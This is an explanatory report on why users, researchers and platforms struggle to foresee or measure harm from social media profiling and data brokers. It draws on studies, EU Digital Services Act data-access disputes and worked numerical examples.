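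GM ended Smart Driver and stopped sharing data with the two brokers in 2024. In January 2026 the FTC finalised an order barring the company for five years from giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies. But LexisNexis and Verisk still sell insurers driving data from car makers, as well as people's credit history, their neighbours' claims and their "shopping activity", according to *The Shadowy Databases Used to Deny Access to Affordable Insurance* (Rouzer, 2026). The article summarises a December report by the National Consumer Law Center and two other groups that campaign for cheaper insurance or credit. Rouzer doesn't say whether "shopping activity" means looking for insurance quotes or shopping in general, and doesn't list social media posts among the data sold.

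The groups' main target is the two companies' databases of past insurance claims. Insurers paid about $3 billion in 2025 for this and other information about customers and the market, and the groups say a single claim can lead to a higher premium or a refusal. In some files, they found accidents wrongly recorded as a person's fault, claims attached to the wrong person, or questions about cover recorded as claims. Someone who phones to ask whether a policy covers a leaking roof could therefore pay more for asking, which few people would expect.

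### What insurers tell their customers

Regulators found that insurers often did not tell customers about data from outside sources or let them correct it. In *2023 Life Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2023), 41% of responding life insurers said they told customers about data they used in pricing and underwriting that the Fair Credit Reporting Act does not cover, and 46% said they let customers correct it. Among home insurers, fewer than 10% told customers more than the law required.

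The NAIC staff's conclusion that most life insurers do not disclose their use of external data should be read with care, because the totals evidently include companies with nothing to disclose. Three insurers said they disclosed their use of online media, although none used it in pricing or underwriting, and 37 said they did not. For medical data, which nearly all of them used, 33 of 44 insurers told customers and 37 of 43 had a way to dispute errors. For scores based on credit history, only 17 of 44 told customers. Disclosure was therefore more common for data that customers already know about than for data that might surprise them.

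## Why can a user not foresee the harm?

An insurer that tells Marta which data it used gives her a chance to dispute mistakes, but only after the event. She has to decide whether to share something much earlier, often within a second or two, when she likes a photograph or joins a group. To decide carefully, she would have to list every use that anyone might make of what she reveals, and then calculate

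expected loss = sum over all uses of (chance of the inference × chance of the use × loss)

To foresee the harm, a user would have to estimate the chance that someone infers a particular fact from her data, the chance that this person then uses it in a particular way, and how much that use would harm her.

Suppose Marta is considering joining a Facebook group for people with bad knees and can think of three ways this might cost her money. The figures in the table are invented.

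| Possible use | Chance of the inference | Chance of the use | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An advert sells her a useless supplement | 60% | 10% | $50 | $3.00 |
| An insurer charges her more | 60% | 0.2% | $1,000 | $1.20 |
| An employer finds out and turns her down | 60% | 0.1% | $20,000 | $12.00 |

The total is $16.20, and most of it comes from the employer, the least likely of the three uses. If the chance of that use were 1% instead of 0.1%, the total would be $124.20, and at 0.01% it would be $5.40. Marta has no evidence for choosing between these figures. She may also have missed a use. A fourth use with a 0.5% chance and a loss of $10,000 would add $50 and roughly quadruple the original total.

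Economists speak of risk when people know the odds and of uncertainty when they don't. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land, but knows all the pockets, the chance of each and the payout, and can calculate the average loss. A user profiled by a social platform doesn't know all the ways the profile may be used, knows none of the chances of harm, and can only guess at the losses.

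Even experts struggle to foresee the harm. Solove, a law professor who has studied privacy for more than 25 years, writes in *Murky Consent* (2024) that he cannot confidently decide whether to share information about his life on Facebook, and he calls his decisions "a wild guess". To assess one company properly, he would have to question its privacy officer and engineers, read its agreements for passing data on, and examine its algorithms, their training data and its security. Even at one day per company, checking 1,000 companies would take about four working years, and Solove thinks there are thousands to check.

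### Data outlast the promises made about them

Marta's table also leaves out time. If a record has the same chance, p, of a harmful new use every year, the chance that this happens at least once in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of harm is 0.1% each year, the chance of being harmed at least once in 20 years is 2%. At 1% a year it is 18%, and at 5% a year it is 64%. Marta doesn't know the yearly chance. She also doesn't know how many years the risk will last, because Meta decides case by case how long it keeps information.

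The company could not tell a user the probability of harm even if it wanted to. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) argue in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* that no company can give proper notice in advance when the goods and services that will use the data do not exist yet. They had already described a second difficulty, the transparency paradox, in which a notice short enough to read leaves out the details that matter, while a notice that includes them would confuse even experienced users. A better-written privacy policy might ease the second problem but could not solve the first.

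Old data can become more revealing even if the user does nothing. Someone who liked the curly fries page on Facebook in 2011 could not have looked up what this suggested about their intelligence, because Kosinski and colleagues did not publish the link until 2013. Old comments also became easier to exploit once language models could guess the writer's age or job from them. A service's owner and rules can change too, as WhatsApp's did when Facebook bought it and later changed its privacy terms.

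Users also cannot predict when the danger will end, because copies of their data may survive. According to the University of Washington's Jackson School of International Studies, Facebook removed Kogan's app after learning in 2015 that he had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica. At Facebook's demand, both certified that they had deleted the data. But copies remained outside Facebook's control, and a former employee later told the *New York Times* that he had recently seen hundreds of gigabytes on Cambridge Analytica's servers. The firm's chief executive told British lawmakers that it had no Facebook data. Facebook did not tell the affected users in 2015, so for about three years they had no reason to ask who held their information.

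Even a well-meaning company can miss the danger in its own data. The technology scholar Zeynep Tufekci gave an example in a 2018 *New York Times* article, republished by Gulf News as *How data breach can profile and track you down*. Strava, an app for recording and sharing runs, had published a world map of where its users exercised, based on about three trillion GPS points. Analysts noticed that American soldiers' runs showed the locations of military bases, possibly including some the United States had not acknowledged.

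Strava's map only added up everyone's routes and did not profile anybody, and Tufekci describes exposure but no resulting attack. Still, each soldier could reasonably have thought that a jogging route was harmless, and Strava evidently thought so too. Tufekci concludes that even companies acting in good faith could not tell users exactly what they were agreeing to.

### Other people's data

The second column of Marta's table contains a mistake that a careful user could easily make. Her decision should depend on how much joining the group would raise the chance of the inference. If the platform would already have a 55% chance of guessing that she has bad knees, from her other behaviour and from what similar people have disclosed, joining adds only 5 percentage points, and the expected loss from joining falls from $16.20 to $1.35. Marta and other people in her position would then be sensible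 to join, but their combined data would improve the platform's guesses about everyone.

One person's disclosure can affect what a company can infer about others, which is called a data externality. Barocas and Nissenbaum call an extreme form of this the "tyranny of the minority". Their example is Target, the American retailer that tried to predict which customers were pregnant. Target knew that a few customers were expecting because they had signed up for its baby shower registry. Its analysts looked for purchases that set these women apart, then searched for the same purchases in everyone else's records. Staying off the registry therefore did not protect the other customers, who had never told Target about a pregnancy.

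The closer the people who disclose something come to being a representative sample, the less anyone else gains by keeping quiet.

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, worked out how this affects the price of data. In a simplified version of their example, with invented amounts, a platform would pay up to $100 for complete information about Ben and the same for Marta. Ben values his privacy at $50 and Marta hers at $300. If their data were unrelated, Ben would sell, Marta would refuse, and nobody would be worse off.

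Now let Ben and Marta be so alike that each one's data reveal 90% of what the platform wants to know about the other. In the model, this share is the square of the correlation between them, ρ, which here is about 0.95. The lowest price that each will accept, once the other has sold, is

price = value of privacy × (1 − ρ²)

Once Ben has sold his information, Marta has only a tenth of her privacy left to protect, so she will accept $30 for hers. Likewise, Ben will accept $5 once Marta has sold. The platform pays $35 for information worth $200 to it and gains $165. Marta and Ben give up privacy they value at $350, so together they lose $315.

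An observer who saw Marta sell her data for $30 would conclude that she hardly cared about privacy, although she values it at $300. Acemoglu and colleagues use this argument against economists who treat people's willingness to give away their data as evidence that they don't mind. Acemoglu's team also found that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse.

The result depends on people valuing privacy differently. If Marta valued hers at less than $100, selling would be efficient, and the externality would only let the platform keep more of the gain. The model also assumes that she knows exactly how much her data reveal, whereas a real user would not know this when choosing.

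Tufekci draws the stronger conclusion that there is no longer any such thing as "individually 'opting out'", in an article quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Think You're Discreet Online?* (2019). This goes a little too far, because the platform still needs some records of a person to link them to a group, and someone who leaves few traces gives it less data.

The externality also undermines the reasoning of people who feel safe because they have nothing to hide. Marta may be certain that she doesn't gamble, but the model's prediction depends on her resemblance to people who do. In the earlier invented example, three quarters of the people the model flagged for a rare trait did not have it. To predict whether she will be a false positive, Marta would need to know which groups she resembles, and she cannot work that out from what she knows about her own life.

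### The price Marta never sees

The harm from a profile is the difference between what happened to a user and what would have happened to the same user without the profile, but the user sees only what happened.

| What Marta sees | What she would need to know |
|---|---|
| An insurance premium | The premium the same insurer would have offered without the data |
| An advert for a badly paid job | Which adverts she would have seen instead, and whether she would have got a better job |
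| Another post about diets | What her feed would have contained, and how she would have felt after reading it |

Asking a neighbour would only partly help. If the neighbour pays $200 less, the reason might be a profile, a different car or a cleaner driving record. The driver whose premium rose by 21% after his car reported his trips could not be sure what caused the increase either, even though he had the report.

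*Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (Solove, 2013) gives a further reason why the size of the harm is hard to judge: people make privacy decisions one at a time, but the harm builds up across all of them. If 200 decisions each cost Marta 25 cents a year, none of them is worth a minute's thought, but together they cost her $50 a year.

The philosophers Milano and Prunkl argue in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* that users may not even recognise the harm as a wrong. They start from a case that the philosopher Miranda Fricker made well known. Carmita Wood was sexually harassed before the term existed, and she struggled to explain what had happened to her. She came to understand it after talking to Lin Farley, who taught at Cornell University. Farley and her students had been comparing their experiences of unwanted advances, which led them to coin the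 term "sexual harassment".

Personalisation makes such comparisons harder. Someone watching videos recommended by YouTube doesn't know what it recommends to anyone else. Milano and Prunkl call this epistemic fragmentation, meaning that people have little or no access to information about one another's circumstances. A woman who sees only adverts for low-paid jobs cannot tell whether everybody sees them. She may know what sex discrimination is and still have no reason to think it is happening to her.

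New kinds of unfairness are even harder to recognise, because software can sort people into groups that match no familiar category. If a platform treated people badly because they scrolled at a certain speed late at night, the victims would have no name for their group and no way to find one another. The platform has records of how it treated all of them, so it is best placed to notice the pattern, but it has the least reason to complain.

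Milano and Prunkl point out that researchers, not the people affected, discovered two of the best-known cases. One team found that Google showed fewer adverts for highly paid jobs when a user's gender was set to "female". Another found that an American healthcare algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients. Two cases don't show how often victims fail to notice, and some people find out, especially when the law lets them demand their file. Milano and Prunkl also accept that fragmentation can be useful, for instance to someone who wants to explore an unpopular idea in private. Social media can also help people with a rare problem find one another, if they know what to search for.

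### What users know about their profiles

Büchi, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2021), in *Making sense of algorithmic profiling*, tested what happens when people see some of what a platform has inferred about them. In late 2019 they asked 292 American Facebook users to open two pages in their settings, one listing the interests Facebook had assigned to them and one listing categories such as education or relationship status. The pages were at least seven steps from the home screen. Only 21% had ever visited the first page and 13% the second. Nearly a third described themselves as "very unaware" that Facebook linked interests to them, and nearly half said the same about categories.

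Of the respondents, 47.6% said the categories described them accurately and 27.7% said they were inaccurate. Some were shocked at how much Facebook knew. Others, including a white woman whom Facebook had apparently labelled as a Black man, were amused by the mistakes. Büchi and colleagues wonder whether she would still have laughed if such an error had led to her being refused a loan.

Many participants explained their profiles by what they themselves had posted, clicked or searched for, and one said Facebook had "Whatever I choose to let it have". A few thought following fewer people would limit what it knew. Only ten people mentioned algorithms, and none mentioned Instagram or WhatsApp, although Facebook owned both. People who think a profile contains only what they supplied will underestimate how likely a platform is to infer something about them, because they don't account for its use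 of data from similar strangers.

People can also trust profiles too much. In *Social Media Profiling Continues to Partake in the Development of Formalistic Self-Concepts*, Engelmann, Scheibe and colleagues (2022) gave 368 American social media users a description of an imaginary platform that profiles its users. Afterwards, 78.2% thought that platforms could judge them accurately, and 80.5% thought so about their politics. The Facebook survey used different questions and a different sample, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but its respondents, who had just read their own profiles, seem to have had less confidence in their accuracy. A user who believes that profiles are nearly always right has little reason to worry about becoming a false positive.

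In the same survey, 90.1% of respondents wanted to understand what platforms had concluded about them, but only 60.2% said they would be motivated to correct mistakes. The share who would actually do so is probably lower, because saying yes to a survey takes less effort than finding a page seven steps into the settings.

Reading the official profile may falsely reassure people. Büchi and colleagues suspect that Facebook showed only a selection it considered presentable, so participants who thought it knew very little could not be sure of that. *Social-HUMINT* (2026) describes software that builds more thorough profiles from people's social media. All 14 participants rated its accuracy at 4 or 5 out of 5, though four complained of outdated content and four of incorrect data. The group was very small and unusually concerned about privacy, so these results show mainly that people can find a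 profile accurate overall while noticing mistakes in it.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) reviews earlier studies of advert profiles and reports that surprise was common among users. *Through Their Eyes* (2025), a study of inferences from social media videos, reports that some users feel powerless and hope that services will treat them well.

The survey in *Beyond PII* is the most direct test of whether people can anticipate an inference. In the summer of 2025, 240 American adults each read four short, invented online comments. A language model could infer one trait of the writer from each comment, such as age, income or occupation. Participants rated how likely the model was to infer each of eight traits, and the researchers counted a trait as spotted if the rating was "likely" or "very likely". Those are two of the five possible ratings, so random answers would spot 40% of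 the traits. The last two figures in the right-hand column were additionally calculated from that 40%.

| Result | Participants | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the traits spotted | 48% | 40% |
| Spotted all four | 8% | 2.6% |
| Spotted none | 14% | 13% |

People most often spotted that the model could infer the writer's location (67%) and least often that it could infer occupation (21%). Age, education and how often they used chatbots made no detectable difference to their scores.

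The researchers then told participants which trait the model had inferred and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it. Only 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. Participants most often paraphrased the comment, which usually left the clue in place. One comment said that people respected the writer more for "driving them around", which suggested a taxi driver. A participant changed this to giving people rides, but the model still guessed the job. When ChatGPT removed the mention of driving, the model could no longer infer the job.

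This test was easy in some ways. Participants knew that the study was about privacy, considered one comment at a time, and chose from a list of eight traits. Marta has no such list, and a platform combines years of her behaviour. But the comments were about strangers, and people might be more careful with their own. The researchers also chose comments that gave a trait away, so the 28% does not measure how often people could protect themselves in everyday life.

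### Do people accept the risk knowingly?

A sensible objection is that everyone knows roughly how free platforms make money, and billions of people use them anyway. Solove partly agrees. He writes that some people want to trade their data for discounts, and others gladly accept adverts in return for free services. He thinks respecting people's autonomy means leaving them some room to make such choices, even bad ones.

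Uncertainty doesn't always make a decision difficult. If Marta would pay $500 a year for what she gets from Facebook, and her most pessimistic reasonable estimate of the harm is $124, she can decide to use it without knowing the exact figure. Most users may be in this position. The calculation is different for someone hiding from a violent former partner, or for a gay man whose family would throw him out, because one rare use of their data could harm them more than the platform could benefit them.

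Users may know that they are trading their data for something without knowing the terms. Solove cites a Pew survey in which 52% of respondents wrongly believed that a privacy policy meant the company kept all their information confidential. He also describes a shop that offers a customer 10% off if she lets it track her on its website. She isn't looking for anything embarrassing that day, so she agrees. The discount is certain and immediate, but any harm depends on what she will look at later and on patterns in other customers' data. People also tend to overvalue immediate benefits and to expect that bad things won't happen to them.

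People's behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how much they value privacy. According to Public Citizen's *Dan Solove takes on the privacy paradox*, Solove argues that a person's decision about particular data in a particular setting does not show how much they value privacy overall. He adds that people can rationally give up on managing their privacy, because the task never ends. The $30 that Marta accepted in the data market supports his argument, since the price was low for reasons unrelated to her feelings about privacy.

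Patients also consent to risks they can't calculate, but Barocas and Nissenbaum point out that their consent is the last of several safeguards. By the time a patient or trial volunteer signs a form for an unusual or especially risky treatment, experts have already judged whether the likely benefit justifies the risk. A user who clicks "accept" often has no safeguard besides that click.

### Forecasting harm for a crowd

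Nobody needs to know who will crash in order to predict roughly how many drivers will, and the same could be true of harm from profiling. Imagine that 2% of a platform's users will suffer some particular harm this year, and that a regulator is watching 1,000 of them. If the harm strikes each person independently, the regulator can expect

1,000 × 0.02 = 20 victims, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4

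so about two times in three the number will fall between 16 and 24. With a million users, the forecast would be 20,000, give or take 140, which is far more precise in proportion. Yet none of the users would know whether he or she was going to be one of the victims.

The 2% figure would still be useful to Marta if somebody published it. She would know the odds for one use on her list, much as smokers can know their odds of lung cancer without knowing who will get it. But an average can be misleading about any one person. The forecast for 1,000 people would be 20 victims whether each person faced a 2% chance, or 40 people faced a 50% chance and the other 960 were safe. Marta would want to know whether she was one of the 40, but that may depend on traits that the platform has inferred and she has never seen.

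The regulator's forecast also relies on users being harmed independently of one another. That is reasonable for scam adverts, which catch people one at a time, but not for a leak, a change of owner or a new rule, which can affect everyone at once. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance of a leak that harms all 1,000 users, and otherwise no one is harmed. The average is 20 victims a year, but the actual number is always 0 or 1,000, so a forecast of about 20 would be wrong every year.

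## Why can researchers and the platforms themselves not measure the harm?

Estimating how many users suffer a particular harm requires a record of what the platform did with people's data, a record of how those people fared afterwards, and a similar group that the platform treated differently. Platforms keep most of the records of what they did private. Doctors, banks and employers know more than platforms do about how people fared. A comparison group usually exists only if someone sets one up.

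### What outsiders can do

| Method | What researchers do | Strength | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Open accounts for invented users and record what appears | They can change one detail at a time | An invented user has no life to harm |
| Donated data | Ask volunteers to record or hand over what they see | The feeds belong to real people | Volunteers differ from other users |
| Purchased adverts | Buy adverts and study who sees them | They test the platform's real delivery system | They learn who saw an advert, not what it did to anyone |
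| Legal access requests | Use a legal right to ask for a person's file or a platform's records | They can reach data that never appear on a screen | Someone else decides what to release |
| Experiments with a platform | Have the company change some users' feeds and compare them with others | They can show cause and effect | The company controls the system under study |

Test accounts mostly show how a platform treats new users. X suspended nearly half of the dummy accounts used by Alizadeh and colleagues. Research assistants published 30 posts from each account over 15 days, but the accounts had no established network of friends and no pictures in their posts. A real user's feed may reflect ten years of behaviour, which researchers cannot reproduce in two weeks.

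Studies that use volunteers' real histories still need careful interpretation. *Fixing Recommender Systems* cites a Mozilla project in which volunteers reported YouTube videos they regretted watching, and 71% of those videos had come from YouTube's recommendations. This proves little by itself, because a YouTube executive said in 2018 that recommendations accounted for more than 70% of viewing time. Mozilla's finding that recommended videos were 40% more likely to be reported than videos people had searched for is better evidence. Even that gap could arise partly because people tend to be happier with something they went looking for.

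Researchers who buy adverts avoid the problem of volunteers, since the people who see the adverts don't know about the study. They have used this method to find racial and gender skew in who was shown job adverts, but they could not follow up the people who missed an advert to learn whether they would have got the job.

A legal request for personal data can reveal a surprising amount, such as the 640 trips listed in the driver's file. But the company decides how to interpret the request, and when the ProPublica reporter asked the same broker for his data, he got no health scores.

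Meta's study of teenagers left open whether upsetting posts make people unhappy or unhappy people attract such posts. Experiments that assign feeds at random can settle this, because the groups start out alike. Researchers can run limited versions without the platform's cooperation. Science Media Centre Spain reports that 1,256 volunteers took part in the 10-day experiment that reordered posts on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. The browser extension used in such an experiment can rearrange the posts X sends, but it doesn't reach people who use the phone app, and 10 days is too short for many harms to develop.

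### Why rare harms need millions of people

Suppose that 1.0 in every 10,000 users would suffer some serious harm this year without profiling, such as a hospital stay for an eating disorder, and that profiling raises the rate to 1.2. On a platform with a billion users, that means 20,000 more victims a year. To detect the rise, researchers would compare a group with profiled feeds to a group without them. The number of people needed in each group is

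n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.0001 and p₂ is 0.00012. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% chance of finding a difference when profiling makes none, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The study would need about 4.3 million people in each group.

With groups of that size, researchers would expect about 430 cases in one and 516 in the other. Chance alone typically moves the difference by about 31 cases, so a gap of 86 stands out. With 10,000 people in each group, they would expect 1 case and 1.2 cases, too few to learn anything from. Even if profiling doubled the rate, they would need about 235,000 people in each group to detect the increase.

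Only a platform can change the feeds of that many people. Some national health services hold medical records on millions, but they don't know what anyone's feed contained. Outsiders therefore tend to study more common complaints, such as feeling bad about one's body, and hope that these rise and fall with the rarer harm. But a feed could easily make many people slightly unhappier without sending more of them to hospital, or the reverse.

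### The dispute over the 2020 election study

The best-known experiments run with a platform took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from CSMaP, New York University's centre for research on social media and politics, sets out the terms. Academics chose the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Meta could not censor the findings, and the lead academic authors had the final say on the text. These are good terms, and the experiments could not have happened without Meta. But Michael Wagner, the outside observer the project appointed, called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model.

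Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reported the experiment that gave some users a chronological feed in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020. One finding in favour of Facebook's ranking was that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had changed the ranked feed partway through the experiment. It introduced 63 emergency measures, known internally as "break-glass" changes, to limit false claims of voter fraud around the election on November 3. The 2023 paper did not report them. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about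 24% between the election and early March. The ranked feed may therefore have shown less untrustworthy news during the experiment than it normally did.

Guess and colleagues partly addressed this in the original paper, where they acknowledged that their results might have differed if they had compared the chronological feed with another ranking system. Their comparison is still valid for the weeks they studied, because both groups used Facebook at the same time, but it is weak evidence about Facebook in ordinary months.

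The emergency measures could have affected 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If they cut the share of untrustworthy content by 24% on those days and had no effect before, a rough calculation suggests that the ranked feed would still have had an advantage without them, but of about 32% instead of 40.9%. However, the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge of election falsehoods could have hidden part of the measures' effect. They also think some of the study's other results might not hold if someone repeated it.

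Outsiders can't settle the question because the public doesn't know when most of the 63 changes began or what each one did. Guess and colleagues registered their research plans in advance, but platforms have no duty to register changes to their algorithms. Bagchi and colleagues add that a company that knew researchers were watching could adjust its feed to look better, though they do not accuse Meta of doing so.

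### What researchers can get in late 2026

In some respects, outsiders had better data in 2022 than they have now. Boutopoulou (2026) writes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that X withdrew free research access in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle the following year. Researchers and journalists had used CrowdTangle to track which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check whether new protections work, such as the default time limits for teenagers that Meta agreed to in its American settlement.

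The most ambitious remedy is Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on large online platforms. Researchers apply directly to the platform for public data, such as an archive of public posts. For data the platform keeps private, they must first get approval from a national regulator, usually the Irish one, because most large platforms have their European base in Ireland. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, lists seven conditions, including that applicants be free of commercial interests, keep the data secure and request only what their project needs.

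One of the first applications shows how demanding the process is. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a request for TikTok data on hidden paid promotion in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The request included material outsiders cannot see, such as the posts users had reported and the internal guidelines for enforcing TikTok's rules. The team applied on October 28, 2025, the day the system opened, and was refused on February 19, 2026, for failing five of the seven conditions. It had not proved that its members were university researchers, because the documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages.

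Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They now see an application for data as a legal procedure that needs a university's lawyers and security staff from the start, and they would be disappointed if such sensitive data came without strict safeguards. The caution is understandable, since Cambridge Analytica got its Facebook data through an academic's app.

Other applicants have also had little success. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported in May 2026 that researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had yet obtained access. According to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said in a talk on September 16 that regulators had still not approved any request for private data. Weller also said that applicants have to guess what data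 a platform holds before they can ask for it. The law requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but she called these underdeveloped and superficial.

The European Commission has had to enforce access even to public data. In October 2025 it reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over this access. SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports that burdensome procedures may often have left researchers with partial or unreliable data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

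According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has since promised to give eligible researchers free access to public data and to stop forbidding them to collect it automatically. The national regulators' joint board judged the plan insufficient, largely because of how X proposed to audit it. The Commission accepted it anyway in July, with clarifications, and gave X six months to carry it out. On November 30, 2026, the Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta, but these concern how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions.

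Britain has no equivalent system in operation. An expert taskforce concluded in September that researchers there still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* that the three companies were also contesting demands for data from Ofcom, the British regulator, and that X called them the most burdensome it had received from any regulator. In July, Meta asked a court to halt Irish inquiries into the recommender feeds on Facebook and Instagram (The Irish Times, 2026, *Facebook parent Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations*).

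### What the companies may not know either

A platform has far more data than any outsider, but most of it describes what people do on a screen. In 2016 a Facebook researcher found that the company's recommendation tools had led to 64% of all joins to extremist groups, according to an internal presentation cited in *Fixing Recommender Systems*. Facebook could count these joins because they happened on Facebook, but it had no similar way to count how many of the people who joined later broke with their families or hurt somebody.

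To measure the harm, a company would have to link profiles to medical, bank or police records. Researchers in Philadelphia did this with the medical records of 999 patients who had consented. Few users would want Meta to do the same for everyone, and the linked records would be more dangerous than the profiles alone.

A company may also lose track of its own data. In 2021, privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising team wrote a memo that the news site Motherboard published the following year. They compared the many kinds of user data in the company's systems to ink poured into a lake, which nobody can get back into the bottle. They wrote that they lacked enough control over how systems used data to promise confidently that a given kind of data would never be used for a given purpose. If that was right, Facebook could not reliably have traced a harmful advert back to the data that caused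 it.

Facebook replied that the memo left out its extensive processes and controls, and so could not support the conclusion that the company was breaking privacy law. In a 2022 court hearing over the Cambridge Analytica affair, a Facebook engineering director said he did not believe any single person could say where all of a user's data was. Meta responded that this was unsurprising given how sophisticated its systems were. In 2024 its engineers described new tools that track data as they move and block forbidden uses, so Meta can probably trace and control data better now than when the memo was written.

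Constant change makes measurement even harder. Platforms retrain their models on new behaviour and routinely test adjustments on some users before releasing them to all. If the rise from 1.0 to 1.2 cases per 10,000 came from ten adjustments that each added 0.02, then by the same formula a test of one adjustment would need almost 400 million people in each group to detect its effect. Almost no platform could run a test that large, so all ten adjustments could pass their tests. A company could look for the combined effect by keeping several million people on the old version for a year, but it would still need to know who had gone to hospital.

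Companies also have reasons not to study harm, because any evidence they find can end up before a jury, and a company that never ran a study can truthfully say it has no such evidence. In November 2025 Reuters reported on court filings by American school districts suing Meta and other platforms. According to the filings, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on a study called Project Mercury, in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The school districts allege that Meta then stopped the research and blamed the result on media coverage of the company, although some of its own staff thought the finding was valid.

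Stone, Meta's spokesman, said that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that it had listened to parents and made real changes to protect teenagers. The criticism of the method is partly fair, because people who give up Facebook know they have done so and may feel better partly because they expect to. But a company that wanted the answer could have designed a better study. Independent economists who paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018 also found a small improvement in wellbeing, though their study had the same flaw. Neither study could separate the effects of profiling from those of the rest of Facebook.

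European law now requires large platforms to carry out an annual assessment of the risks their services create and have outside auditors check their work. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe the resulting reports as legalistic, long and often hard to understand. Tech Policy Press built an AI tool to search them.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports the preliminary finding that Meta did not properly assess how severe or probable the risk from scam adverts was. The risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly reports. Meta rejects the findings, and internal estimates obtained by Reuters suggest that its staff had studied the question in some detail. A company can therefore have figures that its official assessment does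 not use.

### What outsiders have found anyway

Despite secrecy, outsiders have found harms that leave evidence, as reporters did with Facebook's housing adverts and an expert witness did with Flo. Regulators can also ask questions that companies would ignore from a researcher, as the American insurance regulators did.

According to *Fixing Recommender Systems*, the research group Tracking Exposed compared how often TikTok's main feed showed posts by Israeli and Palestinian activists. The group found that Palestinian activists' posts were less visible, while the feed showed videos about the Israeli army to someone connecting through an Israeli address. It could not see TikTok's code, so it could not tell whether TikTok was deliberately restricting posts or the feed favoured local content.

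Leaked documents sometimes reveal what outside testing can't. In 2022 Amnesty International examined Facebook's part in the persecution of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. It drew on a leaked internal document about a video by U Wirathu, a monk known for hate speech. More than 70% of the video's views had come from Facebook automatically playing it after another video. Outsiders would have seen at most the total number of views, not how many came from autoplay. Even the leaked figure does not show how many viewers came to support violence because of the video.

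## Would explanations, consent or legal limits protect users?

If neither Marta nor Meta can predict which use of her data will hurt her, any protection has to work without that prediction. Lawmakers and platforms have tried telling users more, letting them choose, banning certain uses, and making companies test their systems or pay for damage. Explanations and choices still rely on Marta to predict the harm. A ban requires lawmakers to foresee the kind of harm, but not who it will affect. Making a company pay requires no prediction, but someone has to trace the harm back to the company afterwards.

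### Explaining adverts

Facebook introduced a "Why am I seeing this?" notice for adverts in 2014. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues tested these notices by buying adverts aimed at volunteers, so they knew the true targeting. Each notice named at most one of the attributes they had chosen, usually the most common one. For an advert aimed at football fans with a rare illness, the notice would probably have mentioned football but not the illness. Some notices also suggested attributes that the researchers had not chosen.

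The Digital Services Act now requires platforms in the EU to tell people the main reasons they see each advert. Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues (2026), in *A Year Under the DSA*, studied 48,511 such notices that volunteers in Germany collected with a browser extension. They compared platforms using 3,500 notices from each.

| Platform | Explanations with specific details, such as an age range | Explanations that name the source of the data |
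|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 99.6% | 72% |
| Facebook | 98.6% | 84% of the half that the researchers could check |
| X | 76.8% | About 15% |
| YouTube | About 1% | About 15% |

A specific explanation can still tell people very little. About two thirds of the reasons on Instagram concerned time, place or basic facts such as age. If Marta reads that an advertiser wanted women between 30 and 45 in her country, she learns why she was eligible, but not why the platform chose her from millions of eligible women. Most of the remaining reasons are more informative because they list topics she has interacted with.

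YouTube's explanations were sometimes incomplete as well as vague. Benzaamia and colleagues ran the same searches from four new profiles and found 11 adverts that appeared on all of them. The profile with personalisation and search history switched on got "search terms" as a reason. The three with more private settings got a worse explanation, which gave only the time of day and their general location, although the searches had apparently triggered the adverts for them too.

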